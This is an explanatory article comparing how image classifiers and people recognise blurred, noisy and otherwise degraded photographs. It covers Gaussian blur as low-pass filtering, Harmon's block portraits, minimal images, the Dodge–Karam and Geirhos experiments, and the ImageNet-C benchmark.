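# How reliably vision models recognise blurred and degraded images, and how people compare

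## How images are degraded and how people recognise them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category such as "dog" or "bicycle". Since about 2016, researchers have been giving classifiers and people the same recognition tests. They have repeatedly found that a good classifier does about as well as a person on clear photographs, but often does much worse on blurred, noisy or heavily compressed copies of them. Researchers disagree about how far this still holds for the largest current models. The difference matters in practice because cameras miss focus, shake and fog over, while the photographs that developers use for training are mostly sharp.

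People and vision models can both easily recognise a dog on a lawn in a sharp photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a size that many classifiers accept. If blur removes the fur, the eyes and the blades of grass, leaving only a brown four-legged shape on a green field, most people will still say "dog". Those who get it wrong will say "sheep" or "calf", and will probably add that they aren't sure. A model might also output "dog", or it might output "teapot" with a probability of 97%.

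A vision model can be reliable in several ways. Its answers can stay accurate as the image gets worse. Its mistakes can be ones that a person seeing the same image would predict, such as calling a blurred dog a sheep rather than a teapot. Its confidence can also fall when the image contains little evidence, so that a user knows when to look again. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For some uses, a moderately accurate classifier whose confidence falls when it should is better than a more accurate one whose confidence never changes.

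### What a classifier does and how researchers score it

The input to a classifier is a grid of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the classifiers in the early comparisons with people were convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, multiplying and adding as they go, and pass the results on to further layers of filters. The last layer produces one score for each category, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The category with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is the simplest measure of the model's confidence.

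A vision model learns its filters from a large set of labelled photographs. Its weights start out random. After each small batch of photographs, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct labels more probable, and it repeats this many thousands of times. Until about 2021, the photographs usually came from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories.

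Researchers then test the network on photographs not used in its training (ImageNet has 50,000 set aside for this). Its clean accuracy is the share of undegraded test photographs that it classifies correctly. This measures performance on pictures that resemble the training pictures, and performance on other pictures may not be the same. Researchers call a systematic difference between test and training images a distribution shift. Night-time photographs are a distribution shift for a network trained on daytime ones. Blur is also a distribution shift for most networks, because the usual training collections consist mainly of clear, well-focused images, as Jang and Tong (2024) point out in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*.

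To measure how much a shift lowers a network's accuracy, researchers generally use a program to degrade the test photographs in a set way and by a set amount, then score the network again. Each kind of degradation is called a corruption, and its strength is called its severity. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, consists of ImageNet test photographs under 19 corruptions at five severities. Because the photographs are the same at every severity, any fall in accuracy comes from the corruption. But researchers choose the settings for each severity, so fog at severity 3 and noise at severity 3 are not guaranteed to be equally hard, for networks or for people.

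### Blur as averaging and as filtering

Gaussian blur is the most common corruption in this literature and the easiest to describe exactly. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, so a neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ (sigma), in pixels, sets the width of the blur. With σ = 4, a pixel 4 steps away counts 61% as much as the central one, a pixel 8 steps away 14%, and a pixel 12 steps away about 1%. A convolutional network's filters also compute a weighted sum of neighbouring values at each position, but their weights are learned in training.

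The effect of averaging on a picture is easier to understand in terms of spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations. *The Recognition of Faces* (Harmon, 1973) compares this to a musical note, which is a sum of a fundamental tone and its harmonics. A pattern's spatial frequency is how often its stripes repeat, counted per pixel or per image. High frequencies are needed to show fur, print and crisp edges, but low ones are enough to show the overall shape of a dog.

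Suppose the brightness of one such pattern varies as cos(2πfx), where x is the position and f the frequency in cycles per pixel. Averaging around x with weights that are the same on both sides gives cos(2πfx) again, multiplied by the weighted average of cos(2πfu) over all the offsets u. For Gaussian weights that average works out at

exp(−2π²σ²f²).

So the stripes keep their position and spacing, and only their contrast shrinks, to the fraction that the formula gives. With σ = 4 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels (f = 1/8) keeps exp(−4.93) of its contrast, about 0.7%, because the averaging window is wide enough to include both light and dark stripes, which nearly cancel. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 29%, one that repeats every 32 keeps 73%, and one that repeats every 64 keeps 93%. Gaussian blur is therefore a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies and lets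 low ones through, and its effect changes gradually with frequency, with no sharp cut-off.

Since σ and f enter the formula only as a product, a value of σ means little without the size of the image. A blur of σ = 4 pixels destroys the fine detail of a 224-pixel image but would hardly show on a 4,000-pixel phone photograph. Blur halves the contrast of patterns that repeat about every 5.3σ pixels, which is about 21 pixels for σ = 4.

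An ordinary image file stores only 256 levels of brightness. If Gaussian blur leaves 0.7% of a pattern's contrast, even a pattern that spanned the full range now spans less than two levels, and rounding erases any pattern that was faint to begin with. Without rounding, one could in theory recover every pattern by amplifying what remains, because the fraction of contrast that survives the blur never reaches zero.

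### What other degradations remove and add

Gaussian blur removes fine detail without adding anything to the image. Few other degradations are this simple, and the difference matters because an observer may cope with missing information but still be misled by false information.

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc with a fairly sharp edge. Like Gaussian blur, defocus blur removes fine detail in every direction, but it does so less smoothly. Some spatial frequencies vanish completely, while somewhat higher ones remain faintly visible with light and dark swapped. Motion blur averages the image along the direction of movement, so it removes detail only in that direction. If the camera swings sideways past a fence, the upright posts smear together while the horizontal rails stay sharp. Glass blur imitates the view through frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels at random.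 This preserves the coarse layout but makes edges ragged, adding fine structure that wasn't in the scene.

Noise adds random variation on top of the original picture. When each pixel gets its own random amount, the variation is equally strong at all spatial frequencies. Natural photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, so noise hides fine detail first. JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the patterns within each block, the fine ones most coarsely. This removes detail and adds visible seams between blocks and faint ripples beside edges. Lowering the contrast shrinks every brightness difference by the same factor at all frequencies, so a single multiplication would restore the picture, unless differences have become smaller than one brightness level or are lost in the camera's noise. Fog also lowers contrast, but unevenly, and adds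 a pale veil.

### How people see with poor input

People have far more practice with degraded images than their sharp everyday experience suggests, for reasons Jang and Tong describe. The density of the eye's cone receptors, and of the nerve cells that carry their signals onward, falls steeply away from the fovea, the small central patch of the retina, so people see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. They make up for this by moving their eyes several times a second. Even then, the object they look at may start out blurred, because the lens refocuses slowly when gaze jumps between near and far, and objects at other depths stay out of focus. Jang and Tong also cite recordings of shape-selective neurons in the visual cortex, some of which respond more strongly to a blurred shape than to a sharp one. Given all this, it would be odd to call blur a distribution shift for people. Yoshihara,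 Fukiage and Nishida (2023) note in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* that some researchers have suggested that seeing blurry images helps human vision become robust.

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from forced-choise experiments, in which a participant sees a picture and must pick an answer from a fixed list. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues gave 14 people 1,100 trials each. After every picture, the participant clicked one of 16 buttons with labels such as "airplane", "bear" and "oven". The researchers used 16 categories because people can't keep ImageNet's 1,000 in mind. With 16 choices, blind guessing scores 6.25%. The same test works for networks. The researchers average a network's probabilities over all the fine ImageNet categories within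 each of the 16 broad ones, and count the broad category with the highest average as the network's answer. They repeat the test at several strengths of degradation to get a curve of accuracy, then use the curve to find a threshold, which is the strength at which accuracy falls to a fixed level, here 50%.

Experimenters force a choice because cautious people would say "don't know" more often than bold ones, and caution would then be hard to tell from poor sight. A forced choice alone measures accuracy and the pattern of errors, so experimenters who want to measure confidence must also ask for a rating. Percentages from experiments with different numbers of options are not directly comparable, since 60% correct from a list of 28 is a far better performance than 60% from a list of two. It is also unclear how long people should look. Participants in the study by Subramanian and colleagues had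 unlimited time, while other experimenters flash the picture for a fraction of a second. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, observe that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no state from moment to moment, and that people bring a lifetime of seeing to a test, while a network has usually had only its training images.

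### Block portraits and tiny pictures

The best-known demonstration that people can recognise heavily degraded images is half a century old. Harmon, working partly with Bela Julesz, wanted to know how little information a recognisable face needs. He used a computer to divide portrait photographs into a 16 by 16 grid and give each square the average brightness of the points inside it, rounded to one of 8 or 16 shades of grey. The face itself took up an average of 108 of the 256 squares. He showed 14 of these block portraits to 28 people, along with a list of 28 names that included the 14 right ones. They named 48% of the portraits correctly.

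Accuracy varied widely around that average, from 10% for the hardest portrait to 96% for the easiest. Harmon suspected that luck was responsible, since a square might frame an eye neatly or cut it in half. He shifted the grid by half a square in each direction, had people rank the resulting versions by likeness, and repeated the naming test with the best placements. Accuracy rose to 95%, although the numbers of squares and greys had not changed. A severity setting can therefore be a poor measure of difficulty, because moving the grid by half a square made about as much difference as one could expect from a large change in the setting.

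Block portraits become easier to recognise when one squints at them or steps back, because this blurs them and removes high frequencies that the squares added to the original picture. Harmon and Julesz tested which of these frequencies hide the face most, using a block portrait of Abraham Lincoln that held real picture information up to 10 cycles per picture height. Removing everything above 40 cycles got rid of the crisp edges but helped only slightly. Removing just the band from 10 to 40 cycles helped a good deal more, even though the higher frequencies remained. They concluded that false patterns do most harm when their frequency is within about two octaves of the real signal (an octave is a doubling of frequency), an effect known as critical-band masking. When they added random noise to smoothly blurred portraits, noise close to the picture's own frequencies again hid the face more effectively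 than noise further off.

Masking probably does not fully explain why block portraits are hard to recognise. Adding more high-frequency noise can also make the face recognisable again, which a masking account does not predict, and blurring the blocks does not help when viewers only have to tell faces apart.

People recognised smoothly blurred portraits well enough to surprise Harmon. His pictures were 256 points wide, and he blurred them by averaging over a square window in which every point counted equally. With a window 27 points wide, people named 84% of the portraits, again from 28 names. They named about 65% with a 43-point window and almost 60% with a 51-point window, which is a fifth of the picture's width. Guessing would have given 3.5%. The three windows have about the same spread as Gaussians with σ = 8, 12 and 15 pixels. The strongest blur removes the eyes, nose and mouth entirely,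 leaving the shape of the head, the hairline, and the set of the neck and shoulders. One man with a round, bald head was easy to name at any level of blur.

The participants knew all 28 people on the list. Picking out a colleague from a short list by the outline of his head is much easier than identifying a stranger, or deciding whether a smudge is a head at all. The score shows how useful low frequencies are when there are few alternatives, but it does not show that people could recognise what is in a severely blurred picture with no idea of what it might be.

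People also recognise scenes well in degraded images, even though they can't choose from a short list of acquaintances. In Torralba's *How many pixels make an image?* (2009), people viewed photographs at resolutions from 4 by 4 to 128 by 128 pixels. According to the summary in xcorr's *How many pixels make an object like 30* (2011), viewers often beat chance at naming the kind of scene even at 4 by 4 pixels, and reached 75% for outdoor scenes at 16 by 16, the size of a browser tab icon. In *How low can you go?*, which used paintings, birds and faces, people could tell categories apart at better than chance from 2 by 2 pixels. Four coloured squares carry some information about style and palette, which is enough to beat chance even though nobody can see a bird in them.

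### The frequencies people rely on, and the help of context

Harmon's portraits show what information people can manage with, but not what they normally use. Subramanian and colleagues used masking to investigate this. They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, cut the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one of seven octave-wide bands of spatial frequency, at one of several strengths. The more people depend on a band, the less noise it takes in that band to ruin recognition. People were most sensitive to noise in a band about one octave wide, at around 28 to 56 cycles per image.

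This looks like a contradiction when set beside the blur formula. In a 224-pixel picture, 28 cycles per image means stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, and blur with σ = 4 leaves those stripes with 0.7% of their contrast. At 56 cycles it leaves effectively none. The blurred dog has therefore lost nearly all of the band people rely on most. Harmon's worst portraits had lost far more, with little left beyond about 5 cycles per picture.

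However, noise in one band interferes with a picture that still has all its frequencies, whereas blur removes some frequencies and leaves the viewer to work with the rest. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results in people. A reasonable interpretation is that people prefer a middle band when it is available and use coarser information when it is not, which has disadvantages, including slower recognition. In *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time*, observers looked at letters and faces through a small window that followed their gaze, and they needed both a larger window and more time when the targets were blurred. This would make sense if the useful information in a blurred object is in its overall layout, which can't be seen in any small part of it.

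The rest of the scene also helps people recognise an object. They see a grey smear as a car if it is on a road and as a computer mouse if it is on a desk. Torralba found that people viewing scenes of 32 by 32 pixels could name several of the objects in them, including some that are unrecognisable when shown alone. Viewers first work out the scene from its coarse layout, which narrows down what each blob could be.

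Expectation can also mislead people. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* reports seven experiments on how seeing a blurred version of a picture affects later recognition of it. A blurred preview delayed recognition even when it lasted only a tenth of a second, and the effect could persist across a gap of at least 105 seconds. Pictures with pieces missing caused no such delay. The proposed explanation is that a blurred picture prompts a wrong first guess, which then influences how the viewer interprets what comes next. The guessing that lets people recognise a smear on a road as a car therefore also produces errors, though these tend to be errors that other people would understand.

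### Minimal images

All these results concern pictures that people can still more or less recognise. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the point at which people stop recognising an image. They cut patches from ten grey photographs, each of a different kind of object. From every patch that people could recognise, they made five slightly reduced versions, by cropping it a little further or lowering its resolution, and tested those too. They called a patch a minimal recognisable configuration, or minimal image, if more than half of the viewers could name it but no more than half could name any of its five reductions. The search used 3,553 patches and about 14,000 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. No participant saw more than one patch from the same photograph, because anyone who has seen a larger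 patch knows what the smaller one shows.

Recognition drops sharply when an image that people can only just recognise is reduced slightly further. Ullman and colleagues compared each of these minimal images with its reduced versions and found that the largest drop in the share of people who recognised it averaged 57 percentage points, even though the change is hard to notice at a glance. The drop occurred at the same patches for different people, which suggests that they were all using much the same features.

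Ullman's group also tested a deep convolutional network, several older recognition programs, and a model built to imitate the visual pathway of primates. These models, typical of the time, were worse than people at recognising the human minimal images, but the small change that made the images much harder for people to recognise had little effect on the models. Funke and colleagues report that the gap in recognition between minimal images and their reductions was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. Ullman and colleagues took this as evidence that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked. They suspected a top-down stage, in which a first guess at the category prompts a closer check of the parts.

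Funke and colleagues identified a problem with that inference. People had chosen the patches, and each pair in the test lay exactly at the limit of human recognition, so a large human gap was built into the selection. For a model, the same pair was just two similar and rather poor crops. Funke's group therefore repeated the search with BagNet-33 selecting the patches. This convolutional network, which uses only regions of 33 by 33 pixels, shrank and cropped the photographs until its probability for the correct category fell below one half. On Ullman's own photographs, the network's gap at that point was 0.99. An earlier team had also tried machine-selected patches and found the opposite of Ullman's result, with a fairly large drop for the network and a small one for people.

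The 0.99 is a fall in a single network's computed probability, while the 0.71 is a fall in the share of people who answer correctly, which is bound to be less abrupt than one observer's fall. But sudden collapse is not unique to people, however the sizes of the two falls compare. Ullman's experiment does establish that the collapse happens at different points for people and networks. A network can already fail on a patch that nearly everyone recognises, and people can be unable to recognise the last patch that the network identifies before it fails.

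## The first comparisons of people and networks, 2016 to 2018

Ullman's group tested networks on small, awkward crops, but many researchers believed by 2015 that networks had caught up with people on whole, clear photographs. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) cites the evidence, a pair of error rates for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the five best guesses. People got 5.1% of the photographs wrong, and a new network called ResNet got 3.57% wrong.

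That test was hard for people for reasons that have little to do with eyesight. Over a hundred of the labels are dog breeds, and people needed about a minute per photograph. The test was easy for networks partly because nearly all the photographs were good. ImageNet's pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that people tend to upload the best of several attempts. The training photographs came from the same collection, so the test involved no distribution shift.

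Between 2016 and 2018, research groups in Chicago, Arizona and Tübingen tested the belief by degrading the photographs. The networks they used were trained almost entirely on ImageNet. The results apply to the networks of that time and don't establish how well later web-scale models, trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, recognise degraded images.

### Blur, and how much a little retraining repairs

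Vasiljevic and colleagues tested VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of learned weights, on blurred copies of ImageNet's test photographs. They resized each photograph to 384 pixels on its shorter side, so that a given blur was comparable across pictures, then blurred it and shrank it to 256 pixels for the network. The network's top five guesses included the correct label for 90.9% of sharp photographs. Out-of-focus blur lowered this accuracy to 81.5% at a radius of 4 pixels and 61.0% at a radius of 8. Gaussian blur with σ = 4, which spreads light about as widely as a disc of radius 8, lowered it by a similar amount, to 62.4%, and σ = 8 lowered it to 17.4%.

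Accuracy depended on the size of the blur in the network's input. When the researchers enlarged the blurred photographs to 512 pixels, which also enlarged the blur, accuracy at σ = 4 fell from 62.4% to 19.8%. That is close to the 17.4% accuracy at σ = 8 for the smaller size, and in both cases the blur in the input has a σ of about 5.3 pixels.

Blur may have lowered the network's accuracy because blurred photographs no longer contain enough information, because this kind of network can't use the information that remains, or only because its training lacked blurred photographs. To find out, Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, training the finished network for three more passes through ImageNet with blurred photographs included. They made several versions, each with a different mix of blur. The table gives the top-five accuracy, in percent, of the network before fine-tuning and of three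 fine-tuned versions.

| Test photographs | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on sharp and out-of-focus | Fine-tuned on sharp and camera shake | Fine-tuned on strong out-of-focus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Out of focus, radius 4 | 81.5 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 67.0 |
| Out of focus, radius 8 | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Sideways motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

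Training on a mix of sharp and out-of-focus photographs raised accuracy under the strongest out-of-focus blur from 61% to 87%, and barely lowered it on sharp photographs. The blurred images therefore still contained most of the information the network needed, and a network of the same design could use it after small changes to its weights.

Training on either out-of-focus photographs or camera shake improved accuracy on the other, but training on out-of-focus photographs slightly lowered accuracy on sideways motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues think this is because straight motion, unlike defocus, removes detail in only one direction. Their camera-shake training used 10,000 random wobbles, and that variety may be why it helped with everything. The last column shows that a network trained on a single strong blur became useless on sharp photographs.

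Fine-tuning recovered much less of the lost accuracy when the task was to label every pixel with the object it belongs to. The overlap between the predicted and correct regions fell from 70% on sharp photographs to 23% under the strongest blur, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43%. Blur smears the boundaries that this task depends on, so some of the loss probably can't be recovered.

Vasiljevic and colleagues also found that the network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. They measured entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one category and high when it spreads it across many. Average entropy rose from 1.2 on sharp photographs to 3.8 under strong out-of-focus blur. They suggested that a vision system could use high entropy as a cue to request another picture.

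### People against networks on dog breeds

The blur study had no human participants, so it left open whether people would have lost as much. Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk and asked them to tell apart ten breeds of dog, including the basenji, the dalmatian and the miniature poodle. They chose similar categories on purpose, to make the task hard. Participants first looked through 25 photographs of each breed, and they could bring these examples up again during the test, so nobody had to know beforehand what a basenji looks like. They had no time limit. On clear photographs they took a median of six seconds and got 92.9% right. (This leaves out one participant who scored 8%, which is worse than guessing.)

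The test photographs had either Gaussian blur, with σ from 2 to 10 pixels, or random noise at one of five strengths. Each photograph appeared first in its most degraded form. If the participant got it wrong, it came back later in a milder form. A correct answer also counted for all the milder forms. This kept participants from recognising a degraded picture after seeing a clearer version. One small flaw is that an attentive participant could have worked out that a returning picture meant a wrong answer, and ruled out the breed they had guessed. Dodge and Karam tested the networks in the same order, but the networks could not use their earlier guesses in this way.

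Dodge and Karam tested VGG-16, a 50-layer ResNet and a version of Google's Inception network. Each was pretrained on ImageNet and given a new final layer for the ten breeds, which learned from the same 250 photographs the participants had studied. The networks did about as well as people or better on clear photographs, but people were far more accurate on blurred and noisy ones. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the networks on blur or on noise, leaving half the photographs clear. This helped, but people stayed well ahead. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks did the opposite.

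When the photographs were heavily degraded, the networks without fine-tuning classified most of them as one or two breeds. Their mistakes had little in common with people's, although a correlation from so few photographs is a rough measure.

Six seconds gave people time to look around a picture and reconsider, whereas the networks processed it in a single pass. Dodge and Karam therefore ran a second experiment, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), in which eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. The categories were easy, such as butterfly, flamingo and leopard, and people got 99.3% of the clear pictures right.

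People again did far better than networks trained only on clear pictures. This time, networks trained on the relevant degradation came close to people at most strengths, and people kept a lead only at the highest. The shorter viewing time might explain the smaller gap, but so might the easier categories. Dodge and Karam note that colour alone may be enough to recognise some of them, and blur barely changes the pink of a flamingo. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it changed both things at once. It does show that people don't need to look at a picture for seconds to beat a network trained only on clear ones.

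### Twelve degradations and 83,000 trials

The largest of the early comparisons came from Tübingen. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested four ways of degrading pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended this to twelve, with 82,880 human trials. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses these human data as its main benchmark.

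Two of the twelve degradations, conversion to grey and swapping every colour for its opposite, affect only colour. The others are lower contrast, low-pass filtering (Gaussian blur), high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), added noise, rotation, phase noise, power equalisation, and three versions of a distortion called an eidolon, which jumbles the picture locally. Phase noise shifts each of the striped patterns (spatial frequencies) that make up a picture by a random amount. Power equalisation gives every picture the same mix of coarse and fine patterns.

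The participants were students, five or six in most experiments. They sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest. In each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, the picture for 200, and a patch of noise for 200, then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 categories. The noise, called a mask, interrupts the brain's processing of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues used it to limit feedback from later to earlier visual areas, because the networks had no such feedback.

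Six students each judged 160 pictures at each of the eight blur strengths, so the average at each strength comes from 960 trials. That is plenty for detecting a gap of 20 or 30 points, but six students are a narrow sample of people.

The 2018 study tested three networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and a 152-layer ResNet. The networks handled the colour changes about as well as people did. People did slightly better under low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and much better under blur, high-pass filtering, noise, rotation and all three eidolon distortions.

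In the 2017 study, Geirhos and colleagues turned the pictures grey, cut their contrast to 30%, and added uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a different random amount, up to a limit w in either direction on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Without noise, VGG-16 was the best network and got 89.9% right, while people got 80.5%. With w = 0.1, VGG-16 fell to 44.0%, 31 points below people, who fell only to 75.1%. GoogLeNet fell from 81.7% to 34.0%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 70.0% to 19.3%.

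Each network also began to give one answer for most pictures. At w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People kept spreading their answers over the categories. Their mistakes on clear photographs were easy to understand; for example, they called 12% of cats dogs.

Geirhos and colleagues also found exceptions to the pattern of falling confidence that Vasiljevic's group had reported. Entropy mostly rose as the pictures got worse, but all three networks became more confident again at some of the higher strengths of noise and eidolon distortion, and the 152-layer ResNet also did so under strong blur. Requesting a new picture whenever entropy is high would therefore work for moderate blur but could fail on some of the worst pictures.

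### Trained on one kind of noise, helpless with another

Geirhos and colleagues then trained their own networks from scratch, all with a 50-layer ResNet design and 16 outputs, one for each category. They trained one network on clear colour pictures and each of the others on a single degradation at all its strengths, then tested every network on every degradation. The table gives the accuracies they measured, in percent, at one middling strength of each degradation. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

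| Test pictures | People | Network trained on clear colour pictures | Network trained on this degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in colour | 88.5 | 96.7 | – |
| Contrast cut to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 7 pixels | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| High-pass filtering, σ = 0.7 pixels | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Uniform noise, w = 0.35 | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Phase noise, up to 90° | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
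| Rotation by 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |

Blur with σ = 7 removes most detail finer than about six cycles per image. People identified half of these pictures correctly, the network trained on clear pictures identified a fifth, and the network trained on blur identified 92.6%. The pictures therefore contained far more usable information than people extracted in 200 milliseconds. The same was true of every degradation in the table.

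This looks inconsistent with Dodge and Karam's dog-breed experiment, where fine-tuned networks still did worse than people. The difference is probably due to the number of training images. Dodge and Karam's networks adapted to blur and noise with 250 photographs, while the Tübingen networks trained on more than 200,000, roughly a fifth of ImageNet.

The networks did badly on distortions they had not been trained on. Training on blur raised accuracy under phase noise from 23.3% to 46.6%, but lowered it under high-pass filtering from 18.9% to 11.9%. The most striking failure was between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels black or white. The two look much alike to most people. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on it and 10.2% on uniform noise. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on it and 6.2% on salt-and-pepper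 noise, which is no better than guessing.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not help networks handle a kind they had not seen. A network trained on every distortion except uniform noise scored 11.0% on uniform noise, even though its training included salt-and-pepper noise. Another, trained on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise, scored 13.6% on salt-and-pepper noise. Each network scored above 70% on the one of these two noises that it had trained on.

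It is hard to say why the two kinds of noise affect a network so differently when two kinds of blur can have such similar effects. One guess is that a network can cope with salt-and-pepper noise by learning to ignore extreme pixels and use the rest, which wouldn't help with uniform noise because it alters every pixel slightly. Geirhos and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but expected from informal comparisons that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise, which seems likely.

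One reviewer of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* found its overall conclusion unsurprising, since networks can be expected to do poorly on data unlike their training data (NIPS, 2018). The published reviews also summarise the authors' reply that the exact points where people and networks differ are worth examining. The reviewer's point is fair for networks trained on clear pictures, but it is less convincing for the two kinds of noise, because hardly anyone would have chosen them beforehand as an example of very different data.

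### How fair the comparison was

The most obvious concern is viewing time, but people outperformed networks trained on clear pictures whether they saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, for 200 milliseconds with a mask, or without a time limit. If the short exposures had any effect, they put people at a disadvantage, and they may partly explain why people scored only 88.5% on clear colour pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that their method may also have underestimated people because it mixed all strengths of noise at random, and people usually do better when similar trials are grouped together.

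The choice of pictures also favoured the networks. Geirhos and colleagues took their test pictures from ImageNet's training set, so the three ready-made networks had already trained on the clear versions, with the correct labels. These networks still did worse than people once the pictures were degraded.

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues scored each of the 16 categories by adding up a ready-made network's probabilities for all the labels within it, whereas Subramanian and colleagues averaged them. "Dog" covers over a hundred labels and most other categories only a few, so with adding, a network that spread its probability evenly across the labels would answer "dog". But this bias can't explain why the 152-layer ResNet answered "bottle" for nearly all the pictures with strong noise. In 2017 Geirhos and colleagues had instead used the category of the most probable label, and their networks still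 heavily favoured one category. One could also object that a network trained to separate terriers depends on fine detail that a 16-way choice doesn't require, so blur puts it at an unfair disadvantage.

The results for the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained themselves are quite a good answer to both objections. These networks had 16 outputs from the start, so nobody had to convert their answers, and they never had to distinguish breeds of terrier. The one trained on clear pictures still scored 21.1% under blur and 6.2% under noise, while people scored 49.8% and 45.6%. Dodge and Karam also found a human advantage with ten breeds of dog, so it is not limited to broad categories.

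Another reviewer suggested that the researchers were wrong to always treat a network's most probable category as its answer. They could instead flatten the probabilities until answers drawn at random from them were as evenly spread as a person's. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with a 50-layer ResNet under noise of w = 0.1, and its accuracy fell below 10%, compared with about 75% for people.

The most serious objection is that people had more practice with degraded images than the networks did. Participants practised for about ten minutes before each experiment, with a beep and the correct answer after each mistake. They also had a lifetime's experience of seeing things in fog, at dusk and out of focus. Dodge and Karam criticised the 2017 Tübingen study for giving people an unfair advantage, because the networks had no such practice.

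Geirhos and colleagues had discussed people's past exposure in that study. They argued that people can hardly have had much exposure to eidolons, yet at one intermediate strength people recognised 75.3% of them and the networks 38.3% on average. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the same paper explains that eidolons are meant to imitate how objects look in peripheral vision, which everyone has a great deal of experience with. Uniform noise is a better example, because few people spend much time looking at pictures with heavy random grain. High-pass filtering may be a better example too, although it leaves something like a faint line drawing, which is familiar to people.

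Training the networks on degraded pictures, as the 2018 study did, answers the objection more directly. If people did better only because they had seen more degraded images, a network trained heavily on many degradations should begin to cope with new ones. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise and seven other conditions still scored 11.0% on uniform noise, while people scored 45.6% after ten minutes of practice. A lifetime of seeing may still have given people something that eight computer-made conditions did not, such as a far greater variety of poor images.

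## Whether accuracy on clear images predicts accuracy on degraded ones

By 2018 several groups had found that networks lose far more accuracy than people on degraded photographs. But each group had chosen its own networks and its own types and strengths of degradation, so the results left open whether classifiers were getting better at degraded photographs as they got better at clear ones. If they were, developers could keep working on accuracy on clear images and expect accuracy on degraded ones to improve too. Otherwise, someone choosing a classifier for a camera in a foggy harbour could pick the one with the best published score on clear images and get one of the worst for fog.

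### A common test and its two scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C as a shared test for researchers. Its programs apply 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's test photographs, producing 75 degraded copies of each. Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur: defocus, motion, frosted glass, and zoom, which is the smear from a camera moving quickly towards its subject. Snow, frost, fog and brightness represent weather and daylight. The other four are contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and an elastic transformation that stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Some of the programs are partly random, so the fog, for example, is different in every photograph.

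Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions, because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. They wanted to test how well a classifier handles unfamiliar degradations, as people do when they see a new Instagram filter. They allowed training on other distortions, including uniform noise, and supplied four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation), which is why some papers count 19.

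A score on ImageNet-C starts from the error rate, the share of photographs for which a network's most probable category is wrong. Brightness changes do much less harm than noise, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy and hard tests. To put them on a common footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, the network from 2012. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then

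corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

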